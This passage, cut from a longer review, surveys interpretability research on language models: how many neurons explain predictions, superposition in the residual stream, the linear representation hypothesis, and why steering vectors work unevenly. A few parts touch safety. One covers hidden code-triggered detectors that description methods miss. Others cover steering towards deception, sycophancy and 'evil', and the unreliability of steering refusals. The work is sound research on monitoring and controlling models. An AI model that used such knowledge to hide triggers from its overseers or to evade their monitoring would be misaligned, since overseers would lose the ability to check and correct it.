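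These numbers apply to one narrow choice, with everything else in the model held at its average. Preserving all of a model's predictions takes many more neurons. Tigges and colleagues studied this in a mixture-of-experts model, where each MLP layer is divided into many smaller groups of neurons called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. At every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2.0, that increase would typically lower the probability the model gives the correct token by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

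inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of these were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token. Instead of fixing the share of neurons, inneratom-ai fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, the share fell as the models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still went up.

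| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported. Part of the difference comes from how they counted. Their model has a shared expert that works on every token, and they left all of its neurons in place. When inneratom-ai included those neurons, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

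The router may also make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. Each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons process a narrower range of text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity seems to come from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't checked the model from Goodfire's study, and the result may not apply to it because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

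These results show that explaining everything behind one token would take a very long list of neurons, but not that single neurons lack meaning. All 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs could have clear descriptions. A full explanation would also have to cover the connections between neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons for verb agreement and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. They list as a limitation of their method that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

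### Objections from other researchers

Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of attention, and several well-known researchers thought it claimed too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of the coverage in MIT Technology Review, gives three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as ever. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he wasn't offering a full solution, and that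 it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Experiments published in November by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap weaken Potts's first point. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because understanding how a model works takes more than labeling each part. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. There are about 100 billion ways to pair two neurons from different layers, and any pair could interact. One could label 90% of the neurons correctly and still know very little about these interactions.

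testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem, which is that the results depend on the texts that researchers use. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour that they haven't seen before, so a description should also work on unusual inputs. The post suggests trying nonsense text, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. There is a precedent for this worry. As Shone and Dunlap mention, researchers reported in 2021 that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The passages that Tigges and colleagues had a model write do go beyond their collection of text, but those passages came from the descriptions, so they weren't a search for inputs that the descriptions fail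 to predict.

### Why clean neurons don't make clean coordinates

The coordinates of the residual stream could lack meaning even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one main job, because each neuron writes to nearly all the coordinates. A model with 32 layers of 9,216 neurons has 294,912 output vectors, all added to a stream of a few thousand coordinates. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, and a stream of 4,096 coordinates, which makes 108 output vectors per coordinate.

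The value of coordinate 700 is the sum of what all these neurons, attention, and the token's starting vector contribute. If 10,000 neurons are equally active and their output vectors have the same length and point in unrelated directions, any one neuron contributes about a hundredth of the typical total. Knowing exactly what each neuron means wouldn't help someone who could see only that total. There are exceptions, such as the neuron behind Llama-3.2-1B's massive activations, whose output vector is concentrated in a few coordinates.

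The rotation argument leads to the same conclusion without assumptions about sizes. In the rotated model, the "John" neuron is active on the same texts and still promotes "John", so descriptions of neurons remain true. But the rotation changes the entries of the neuron's output vector and the number in each coordinate, so a description of coordinate 700 is generally no longer true.

In their verb experiment, Arora and colleagues built circuits from neurons and also from the entries of the MLP's output, which use the same axes as the residual stream. The second kind had to be about 100 times larger to work as well. The researchers attribute this to the neurons' privileged basis.

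Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the residual stream would still have superposition, because hundreds of thousands of output vectors have to overlap in 4,096 coordinates. Some of this overlap is harmless because several neurons may write nearly the same output, but neurons with different functions can interfere with one another.

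## Whether a direction has one meaning

If single coordinates of the residual stream are the wrong place to look for meaning, the usual alternative is directions. There is good evidence that some concepts roughly fit the view that each concept has its own direction, which means the same thing in every context and at every strength. But *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) presents steering vectors that push a model towards quite different behaviours depending on their length and on which other vectors accompany them.

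### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers call this view the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as the claim that a layer represents features as a weighted sum of vectors, the same account as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Hewitt takes two more specific claims from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah. One is what Olah calls composition as addition, where the model represents feedback in an informal style, for example, by adding a vector for feedback to a vector for informal writing. The other is intensity as scaling. If a text is probably but not certainly about Monday, for instance, the model adds a shorter vector along the Monday direction.

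If a vector's length represents a concept's intensity, a higher steering strength should produce more of the same behaviour. If concepts combine by addition, adding two steering vectors at once should produce both behaviours.

The hypothesis has a weak form, that some features are directions, and a strong form, that all features are. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Researchers who test for directions mostly find the concepts that have them, so even a long list of successes is weak evidence that all concepts do.

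The word "linear" is ambiguous too. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* identifies at least three meanings researchers have given it. For steering, the most important distinction is between reading a concept with a dot product and producing it by adding a vector, and one could be possible in a model without the other.

### Reading and adding

Linear probes provide evidence about reading. To build one, a researcher collects activation vectors *h* from texts with and without some property, then trains a vector *w* and a cut-off so that *w* · *h* is above the cut-off only when the property is present. Reading along (1, 1, 1) in the French example is a linear probe. If a probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about the property that one dot product can extract, but the model might never use that information.

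When a steering vector works, it is evidence about the effect of adding that vector to a model's activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts researchers have found as linear directions.

Separately trained models also seem to arrange their representations in similar ways. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's activation vector at the word "France", rotated it, rescaled it by a single factor, and substituted it for another model's vector at "Germany" in the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The second model then answered "Paris". Across 12 models, such transfers worked in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the researchers used the second model's own vector for "France". More flexible maps rarely did better. Since rotations preserve angles,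 the models must have similar angles between their representations of facts, even though their coordinates differ. But the researchers moved whole activation vectors, so the experiment doesn't show which directions within them carry which meaning.

A successful steering vector also doesn't have to be the model's own direction for a concept. If it were, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the one for that concept. Shukla (2026) tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, using four steering methods at five layers. The concept's feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. This may be partly because autoencoders can miss features that the model uses.

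### Directions tied to words

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept and look for its direction. To find out what an unknown direction means, researchers need a method that works the other way round. One such method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used on neurons' output vectors. It comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary:

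1. For one token at one layer, calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of the residual stream would change each coordinate of the final stream, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and 1,000 prompts. This removes effects that are specific to one context.
3. Multiply the average by the final matrix, which turns the stream into token scores. Each row of the result is the J-lens vector for one token.

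The dot product of an activation vector with the J-lens vector for "spider" estimates how much that activation raises the score of "spider", now or later in the text, across typical contexts. The model may still never write the word.

There are more tokens than coordinates, so the J-lens vectors overlap. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) still reads a direction in two ways. The first ranks all tokens by the dot product of their J-lens vectors with the direction. The second searches for a few J-lens vectors whose sum, with only positive weights, is close to the direction. Ranking tends to return more near-synonyms than the search does.

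In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a time. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of the variance lies outside these word-linked combinations.

The small word-linked part of a concept's vector has a large effect on what the model can name. To build a vector for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Typically, only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance was in its word-linked part. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Inside the model, they replaced the chosen item with another.

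| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Word-linked part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remaining part | 5% |

All the changes were scaled to the same size, so their strength doesn't explain the difference. The difference results partly from the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output words.

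Experiments are more informative when the answer isn't the exchanged word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, the researchers made the same exchange of "France" for "China" in four prompts. The model answered "Beijing" for the capital, "Chinese" for the language, "Asia" for the continent and "Yuan" for the currency. The direction therefore stood for the same country in four different computations, which is strong evidence that it has one meaning.

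But a direction with one meaning may not contain all of the model's information about a concept. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The direction controls answers about the language but not which language the model writes in, so producing French text would require changing something else.

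Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, also found that most of the residual stream has little direct connection to the next token. In 18 open models, the part of the stream closest to the predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts with one-word answers. The models still needed the thousands of other dimensions to produce their output.

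The basic version of the J-lens covers only single-token concepts. The J-lens's results are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

### Text that activates a direction

Another way to interpret a direction is to find text that makes the model's activations point in that direction. Searching a large collection of text works only if the collection contains a good example. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the text instead. They inserted a direction into the activations of a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and rewarded the copy when its text gave the original model activations with high cosine similarity to that direction. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model.

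The researchers tested the method on steering vectors whose concepts they knew. Some vectors were differences of means, and others were trained by an algorithm that adjusts the vector itself until it steers well. Another language model read eight of the generated texts and chose the matching concept from a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Source of the texts or description | Differences of means (334 concepts) | Trained vectors (119 behaviours) |
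|---|---|---|
| Generated to activate the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Texts known to express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

A natural-language autoencoder uses one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. It did about as well as the new method, but its descriptions were roughly four times as long as the generated texts.

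The test shows that the judge can usually identify a steering vector's intended concept, but it doesn't rule out other meanings. Suppose a vector represents both French and cooking, and the generated texts are French recipes. If "cooking" isn't among the ten options, the judge will choose "French" and be marked correct.

Some directions also have a precise function that the method can't describe. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to the model that each detect a trigger along one direction. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway, 69% of the generated texts named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code such as 864. The additions for codes still responded to 95.3% of new prompts containing the right code and only 0.1% of prompts containing other codes.

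### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt tested whether a direction can have more than one effect. He used gradient descent to learn a single vector *v* and four strengths for it. The training objective favoured the desired responses but penalised large changes to the model's output probabilities.

Adding α₁v made the model do only the first task, adding α₂v made it do only the second, and so on for all four. One task was to give a negative response to a harmless request, such as writing a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. The four vectors differ only in length, so the cosine between any two of them is 1, and they would seem identical if compared by cosine similarity.

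In a second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered the model to do a different task. When he added both, the model did an unrelated third task instead of combining the other two.

These results contradict the predictions of intensity as scaling and composition as addition. They are possible because the stream only adds vectors together, while the neurons that read it apply nonlinear functions. Suppose adding v₁ raises a reading r₁ from 0 to 1, adding v₂ raises another reading r₂ from 0 to 1, and three later neurons promote three different behaviours:

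| Vector added | Behaviour 1: ReLU(r₁ − r₂) | Behaviour 2: ReLU(r₂ − r₁) | Behaviour 3: ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each vector alone produces its own behaviour, but their sum produces only the third. A few neurons can also make the effect depend on strength. If *r* is the reading along a single vector, then

ReLU(r − 1) − 2 × ReLU(r − 2) + ReLU(r − 3)

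is 1 when *r* is 2, and 0 when *r* is 1, 3 or 4. Raising each of the three thresholds by 1 gives a combination that responds at 3 instead. With enough neurons, one direction could control a different behaviour at each of several strengths. A real model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and many overlapping features, so an algorithm that searches for such a vector has plenty to work with.

The tools that describe directions in words can't detect this dependence on strength. Doubling a vector doubles its dot product with every J-lens vector, so the ranking of tokens stays the same. The text-writing model rescales each direction before inserting it, and the cosine in its reward doesn't depend on length. Both tools would therefore give Hewitt's vector the same interpretation at all four strengths.

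### Whether the vectors are natural

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent can find vectors that the model would never produce while reading text. The hypothesis is about how a model represents concepts, and the model's response to unusual inputs might reveal little about this. On this view, a difference of means or a direction from a sparse autoencoder would be better evidence, because both come from the model's own activations.

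Hewitt disagrees, and sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. He argues that averages of activations are strange objects in a space with so many dimensions, and that it isn't clear what should count as a basic feature. He also points out that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better and damage the text's quality less. He asks critics who think the distinction matters to define naturalness in a way that excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

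His argument about performance is the weakest part of this reply, because a vector can steer well without matching anything the model represents. But he is right that the alternatives have problems too. Korznikov and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders with random directions can score nearly as well as trained ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that a judge could identify the intended behaviour of most trained vectors from text that activated them, which suggests that training doesn't usually produce meaningless vectors. The trained vectors were somewhat harder to identify than the differences of means, but the two groups covered different concepts, so it isn't clear that training was the reason.

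One could try to define naturalness by comparing a push with changes that occur in the model without steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by measuring how much the activations differ between a correct prompt and a shuffled version, then checking whether a steering vector still works when scaled to that difference. A limit on the push's size might exclude some of Hewitt's four strengths. One could also require that some real text makes the model produce the vector at the strength used.

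The vectors show that we can't infer what a direction means from its effect at one strength, or predict the combined effect of two vectors from their separate effects. They don't refute the weak form of the hypothesis, and Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear. The strong form could also be true, because a model might store each of its own concepts along a direction and still respond erratically to vectors it never produces itself. Hewitt concludes that researchers should evaluate each intervention thoroughly instead of relying on linearity, because safety work depends on controlling and monitoring models reliably.

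There is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to specially constructed vectors. Hewitt cites work by van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who found it difficult to steer models towards several concepts at once, though both groups found ways to improve the results. Networks can also learn on their own to use a vector's length for something other than intensity. In a 2024 experiment by Csordás and colleagues, small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, learned to repeat sequences by storing the items with a different magnitude for each position. Hewitt called this a great counterexample to strong versions of the hypothesis, but wanted one in large language models.

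### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction because their values form a cycle. The days of the week are an example. Suppose a model places them evenly around a circle in two dimensions:

| Day | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
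| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither dimension alone identifies the day. For example, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 in the first. With both dimensions, a model can do calendar arithmetic by rotating the vector. Rotating it about 154 degrees moves it forward three days, such as from Friday to Monday.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports such circles in real models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, grouped similar directions that the autoencoders had learned, and examined the part of the activations that each group reproduced. GPT-2 Small had circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers moved the activations around a circle while the model answered questions about dates, and the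 answers changed as expected, which shows that the models use the circle.

The first version was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). The new title is more accurate, because each day is still easy to read with a dot product. In the example, reading along Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the rest. Hewitt makes a similar point, and treats circles as a richer kind of linear structure rather than a strong counterexample.

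Adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives (0.78, 0.97), which points in the same direction as Tuesday. If each day counts as a separate concept, adding two concepts gives a third, as in Hewitt's second experiment, although here the third is related to the other two. The days also illustrate why Hewitt is wary of averages, since the average of all seven is (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any day.

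The number of directions needed to control a behaviour can also depend on the situation. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) reported that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and that several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general, even five directions together weren't enough.

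A single everyday word can also cover behaviours that depend on different directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering vectors to four open models while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they did risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the answers and the choices. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore have little effect on the risks it takes.

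## Why steering works better for some behaviours than others

Steering is often called coarse, but the word can refer to several separate claims, and the evidence for them differs. One is that steering works only for broad behaviours, such as being cheerful, and not for narrow ones, such as mentioning cats. Another is that it doesn't adapt to context, so the same steering helps with one question and backfires on another. A third is that it changes much else besides the intended behaviour, such as whether the model still answers the question.

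### Broad and narrow behaviours

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours of five types on Llama 3.1 8B. It steered the model with a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 and compared this with telling the model which role to play. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
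|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth type, formatting, gave mixed results. Steering worked well for double spacing, but it was often less effective than a prompt for writing in capitals. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the facts and vocabulary needed to imitate a particular person.

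The table's ranking is less certain than it looks. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength in a separate experiment, archetypes and formatting reached the highest scores, and personality traits peaked lower. They also used only one layer of one model. A chatbot may score high on agreeableness without steering, and comparing steering with prompting can't show whether it does.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts. A response counted as a success only if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. With differences of means, formatting concepts such as emojis succeeded in 9 to 12% of cases, compared with 20 to 30% for concepts about content and manner. The rates are all low, partly because they seem to include steering strengths that were far too weak or too strong. The content and manner group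 also contains narrow concepts, such as mentioning machine learning, so the result shows that formatting is hard to steer but provides little evidence about narrow topics.

A more direct comparison comes from Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, where "rank-1" means adding a single vector. Their 20 concepts include both narrow topics and broad traits. For each one, they searched for the best layer and strength, and scored every setting by averaging two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how strongly the responses expressed the concept and one for coherence. A fluent response that ignored the concept would therefore score about 50. These are the best scores they found for six of the concepts:

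| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 82.8 | 90.0 | 83.5 |
| Seafaring | 74.4 | 90.8 | 83.5 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 61.4 | 81.9 | 66.1 |
| Humour | 76.3 | 86.6 | 77.5 |
| Sycophancy | 64.0 | 84.8 | 67.6 |
| Evil | 55.3 | 79.8 | 59.9 |

Cryptography and seafaring, both narrow topics, were much easier to steer towards than evil, a very broad behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, the best vector for evil scored barely higher than a fluent response with no evil in it would. Safety training discourages evil responses, so breadth may not be the reason. The Golden Gate Bridge, the narrowest of the six targets, was harder to steer towards than cryptography or seafaring.

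Steering can also work well when the narrow target is a language. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* made small models answer in German, using a difference of means between German and English versions of the same questions and answers. Turkish was the first choice, but the models didn't know it well enough. Like the results for public figures, this suggests that what the model already knows matters more than how narrow the target is.

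### One vector, opposite effects

A vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were among the first to examine this closely. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single behaviour or attitude, and measured the model's preference on each question as

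m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

They calculated *m* at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. If *m* is −2 at a strength of −1, 0 without steering and 2 at a strength of 1, the slope is 2, and the vector works as intended. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite effect, which happened on almost half of the questions in several of the sets.

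Some of the variation came from the question format. Although the answer letters were randomised, the models were easier to steer when the answer matching the behaviour had a particular letter. That letter was B in a set about accepting correction and A in one about self-awareness. Such biases explained a large share of the variation between questions in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

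In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun and colleagues followed this up by testing steering on Llama-2-7B with 36 sets of questions. Steering shifted the model's preference the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% in the most reliable set to 50% in the least reliable.

Better prompts didn't solve the problem. The researchers built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and the vectors performed about equally well, even though some pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.07. More examples probably wouldn't have helped much either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that for most behaviours, a vector made from 150 examples already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500.

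What did predict reliability was the geometry of the examples. Steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were far apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = distance between the two averages / standard deviation within each group

If the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. If the values are also normally distributed, only 6% of examples are closer to the other group's average than to their own. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the share rises to 31%.

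Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.05). But they measured the difference between the groups without dividing by the spread, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Later work used these measures to predict where steering would succeed. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) calculated d′ at 22 layers for five behaviours in three models, then steered only at the three layers with the highest values. On multiple-choice questions, this gave a median of 97% of the improvement from testing every layer, with 15 test runs instead of 110. It worked nearly as well for longer answers. They couldn't consistently predict whether steering would succeed on a particular input. An input's position along the steering vector helped predict this for multiple-choice questions when d′ was high, but not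 reliably for open-ended responses.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) extends the geometric approach to directions from sparse autoencoders. Geometric measures predicted how easy the directions were to steer with, and adding a measure of how often they were active together did little to improve the prediction. The second finding is weak because 59 of the 75 directions were never active in the small set of prompts used for the comparison.

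Fan and colleagues had more success with individual inputs by waiting until the steered model had produced a few tokens. They compared its activations with those of the unsteered model on the same text and trained a classifier to predict whether the push would be too weak, successful or too strong. On new concepts, the classifier scored about 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It recognised excessive pushes best and often mistook successful ones for weak ones. Such a classifier can help someone choose a strength for each input, but it doesn't change the direction of the push.

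### What an average keeps

One reason for the uneven results is the averaging used to make the vector. Suppose the difference between the two activation vectors in pair *i* is

dᵢ = s + eᵢ

where *s* is the same in every pair and eᵢ depends on the context. The average is *s* plus the average of the eᵢ. If the eᵢ point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out and leave *s*.

Suppose the differences in three contexts are (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0). Their average is (1, 0), which is exactly the change required in the third context. In the first, the cosine between the average and the required change is only 0.45. Adding the average there produces the shared part of the behaviour without the part specific to that context.

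This could explain why German is easy to steer towards and Marie Curie is hard. German sentences all differ from their English versions in some of the same ways, so the average keeps a large common part. Imitating Marie Curie requires different facts in an answer about radioactivity than in one about her childhood, so the average may keep little more than a general manner. It could also explain why steering works well for some broad behaviours, such as a cheerful tone, which can be added to almost any answer. Nobody has tested this explanation on these cases, but it implies that steering success depends on how similar the required change is across contexts, rather than on how broad the behaviour is.

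The source of the activations also affects what the average keeps. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards targets such as mentioning cats or coffee, using many emojis and refusing requests. They varied only the source of the activations. Steering succeeded 48% of the time when they used the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and 20% of the time when they averaged over the tokens of answers that showed it.

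Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, not what it has already written. But activations taken just before the answer also reflect the question and the chat format. The researchers removed these influences by subtracting activations from a matching prompt with the same ending but no request for the behaviour. This gave better results than the usual difference between activations from examples with and without the behaviour.

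### Concept granularity

Robertson and colleagues measured how much the required direction changes with the context. They call their measure concept granularity and calculate it as follows:

1. A language model reads a definition of the concept and writes five pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair encourages the concept and the other discourages it.
2. The model under study receives 100 questions with each prompt. For every question and pair of prompts, the researchers subtract one activation vector from the other at the last token before the answer. This gives 500 differences per layer, which they rescale to a length of 1.
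3. They average the cosines between all possible pairs of differences. This is the overall agreement, *A*.
4. They do the same using only pairs of differences from the same question. This is the within-question agreement, γ.
5. Granularity is γ divided by *A*, averaged over the layers.

The 500 differences form 124,750 pairs, of which only 1,000 share a question. The overall agreement therefore depends almost entirely on λ, the agreement across questions:

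A = 0.008γ + 0.992λ

Here are two invented concepts whose prompts agree equally well on any one question:

| | Stable concept | Context-dependent concept |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within questions (γ) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agreement across questions (λ) | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Overall agreement (A) | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Granularity (γ/A) | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Average cosine with the mean vector | 0.74 | 0.45 |

The last row follows from the overall agreement, because the average cosine between many vectors of length 1 and their mean is approximately √A. For the context-dependent concept, the averaged vector poorly matches the vector needed for most questions, even though the prompts agree reasonably well on each question. The example exaggerates the differences between real concepts, for which the measured values ranged only from 0.73 to 1.30.

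Across the 20 concepts and three models, higher granularity correlated with a lower best score (−0.46) and a longer search for good settings (0.44). Each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and there are clear exceptions. In Gemma 3 27B, references to books and news media had the highest granularity, 1.18, but still reached a score of 87.6. Apathy had a granularity of only 0.82 but the lowest score, 74.2. The scoring method may partly explain apathy's low score, because apathetic answers got low coherence ratings even when the researchers produced them with a prompt.

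Granularity measures how much the required change varies between contexts, but the term misleadingly suggests a measure of how narrow a concept is. Robertson and colleagues describe high-granularity concepts as very specific and low-granularity ones as abstract, which doesn't fit their own figures well. In Gemma 3 27B, cryptography has a granularity of 0.74, compared with 1.01 for humour and 1.02 for evil. A broad trait like humour can have a higher granularity than a narrow topic because it may require a different change for each question, while the topic can require nearly the same change in every context.

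A low granularity can mean that the prompts disagree, as well as that the concept is stable. Many of the measured values are well below 1, which shouldn't happen if granularity measured only how much the direction varies between questions. It can happen when the wording of the prompts matters more than the question. Suppose differences made with the same pair of prompts have a cosine of 0.8 across questions, while those made with different pairs have a cosine of 0.5, whether or not the question is the same. Within a question, all comparisons involve different prompts, so γ is 0.5. Across questions, a fifth of the comparisons involve the same prompts, so λ is 0.56. The granularity is then about 0.89, although the question has no effect.

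### Whether one vector is enough

One interpretation of the link between granularity and poor steering is that no single vector can control a concept whose direction changes with the context. Braun similarly argues that steering is unreliable for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along one direction, because adding the same vector to every input is too simple an operation. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise points out that ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, while natural activations may lie along a curve.

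Robertson and colleagues favour the other interpretation, that a usable vector usually exists but is hard to find. Many combinations of layer and strength work well for some concepts, but only a few do for others, and a study that tests one fixed layer will probably miss those few. When the researchers searched only the 15 layers with the highest overall agreement, the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best score itself hardly changed.

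Their results for Gemma 3 27B support this interpretation. The five concepts with the highest granularity scored between 87.0 and 90.7. Four were less than two points below the average score for prompting, and the fifth, the concept of using many numbers, was almost five points above it. The comparison slightly favours steering, because the researchers chose the best steering settings on the same questions they used for the final score. Results were weaker in the other models, and in Llama 3.3 70B the concept about books and media reached only 69.8.

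An appendix to the same work comes closer to the first interpretation. On average, 42% of the variation in direction depends on the question, 16% on the prompts, and 42% on the particular combination of the two. Robertson and colleagues conclude that no single vector can serve all contexts when the question's share is large. They also tried to build better vectors for eight concepts. Giving less weight to inconsistent prompts changed the score by 0.1 points, dropping the worst prompt lowered it by 0.7, and using the main direction in which the questions differed lowered it by 18.8. These failures show that the problem is hard to fix by rearranging the same data, but they don't rule out a better vector found another way.

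The two interpretations differ partly because they are based on different standards. A vector may be good enough on average over 100 questions and still fail on some of them. Robertson and colleagues searched for the best average, whereas Tan and Braun counted individual failures. Occasional failures are acceptable when steering a model to mention the sea more often, but not when relying on steering to make it refuse dangerous requests.

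### Small components that do damage

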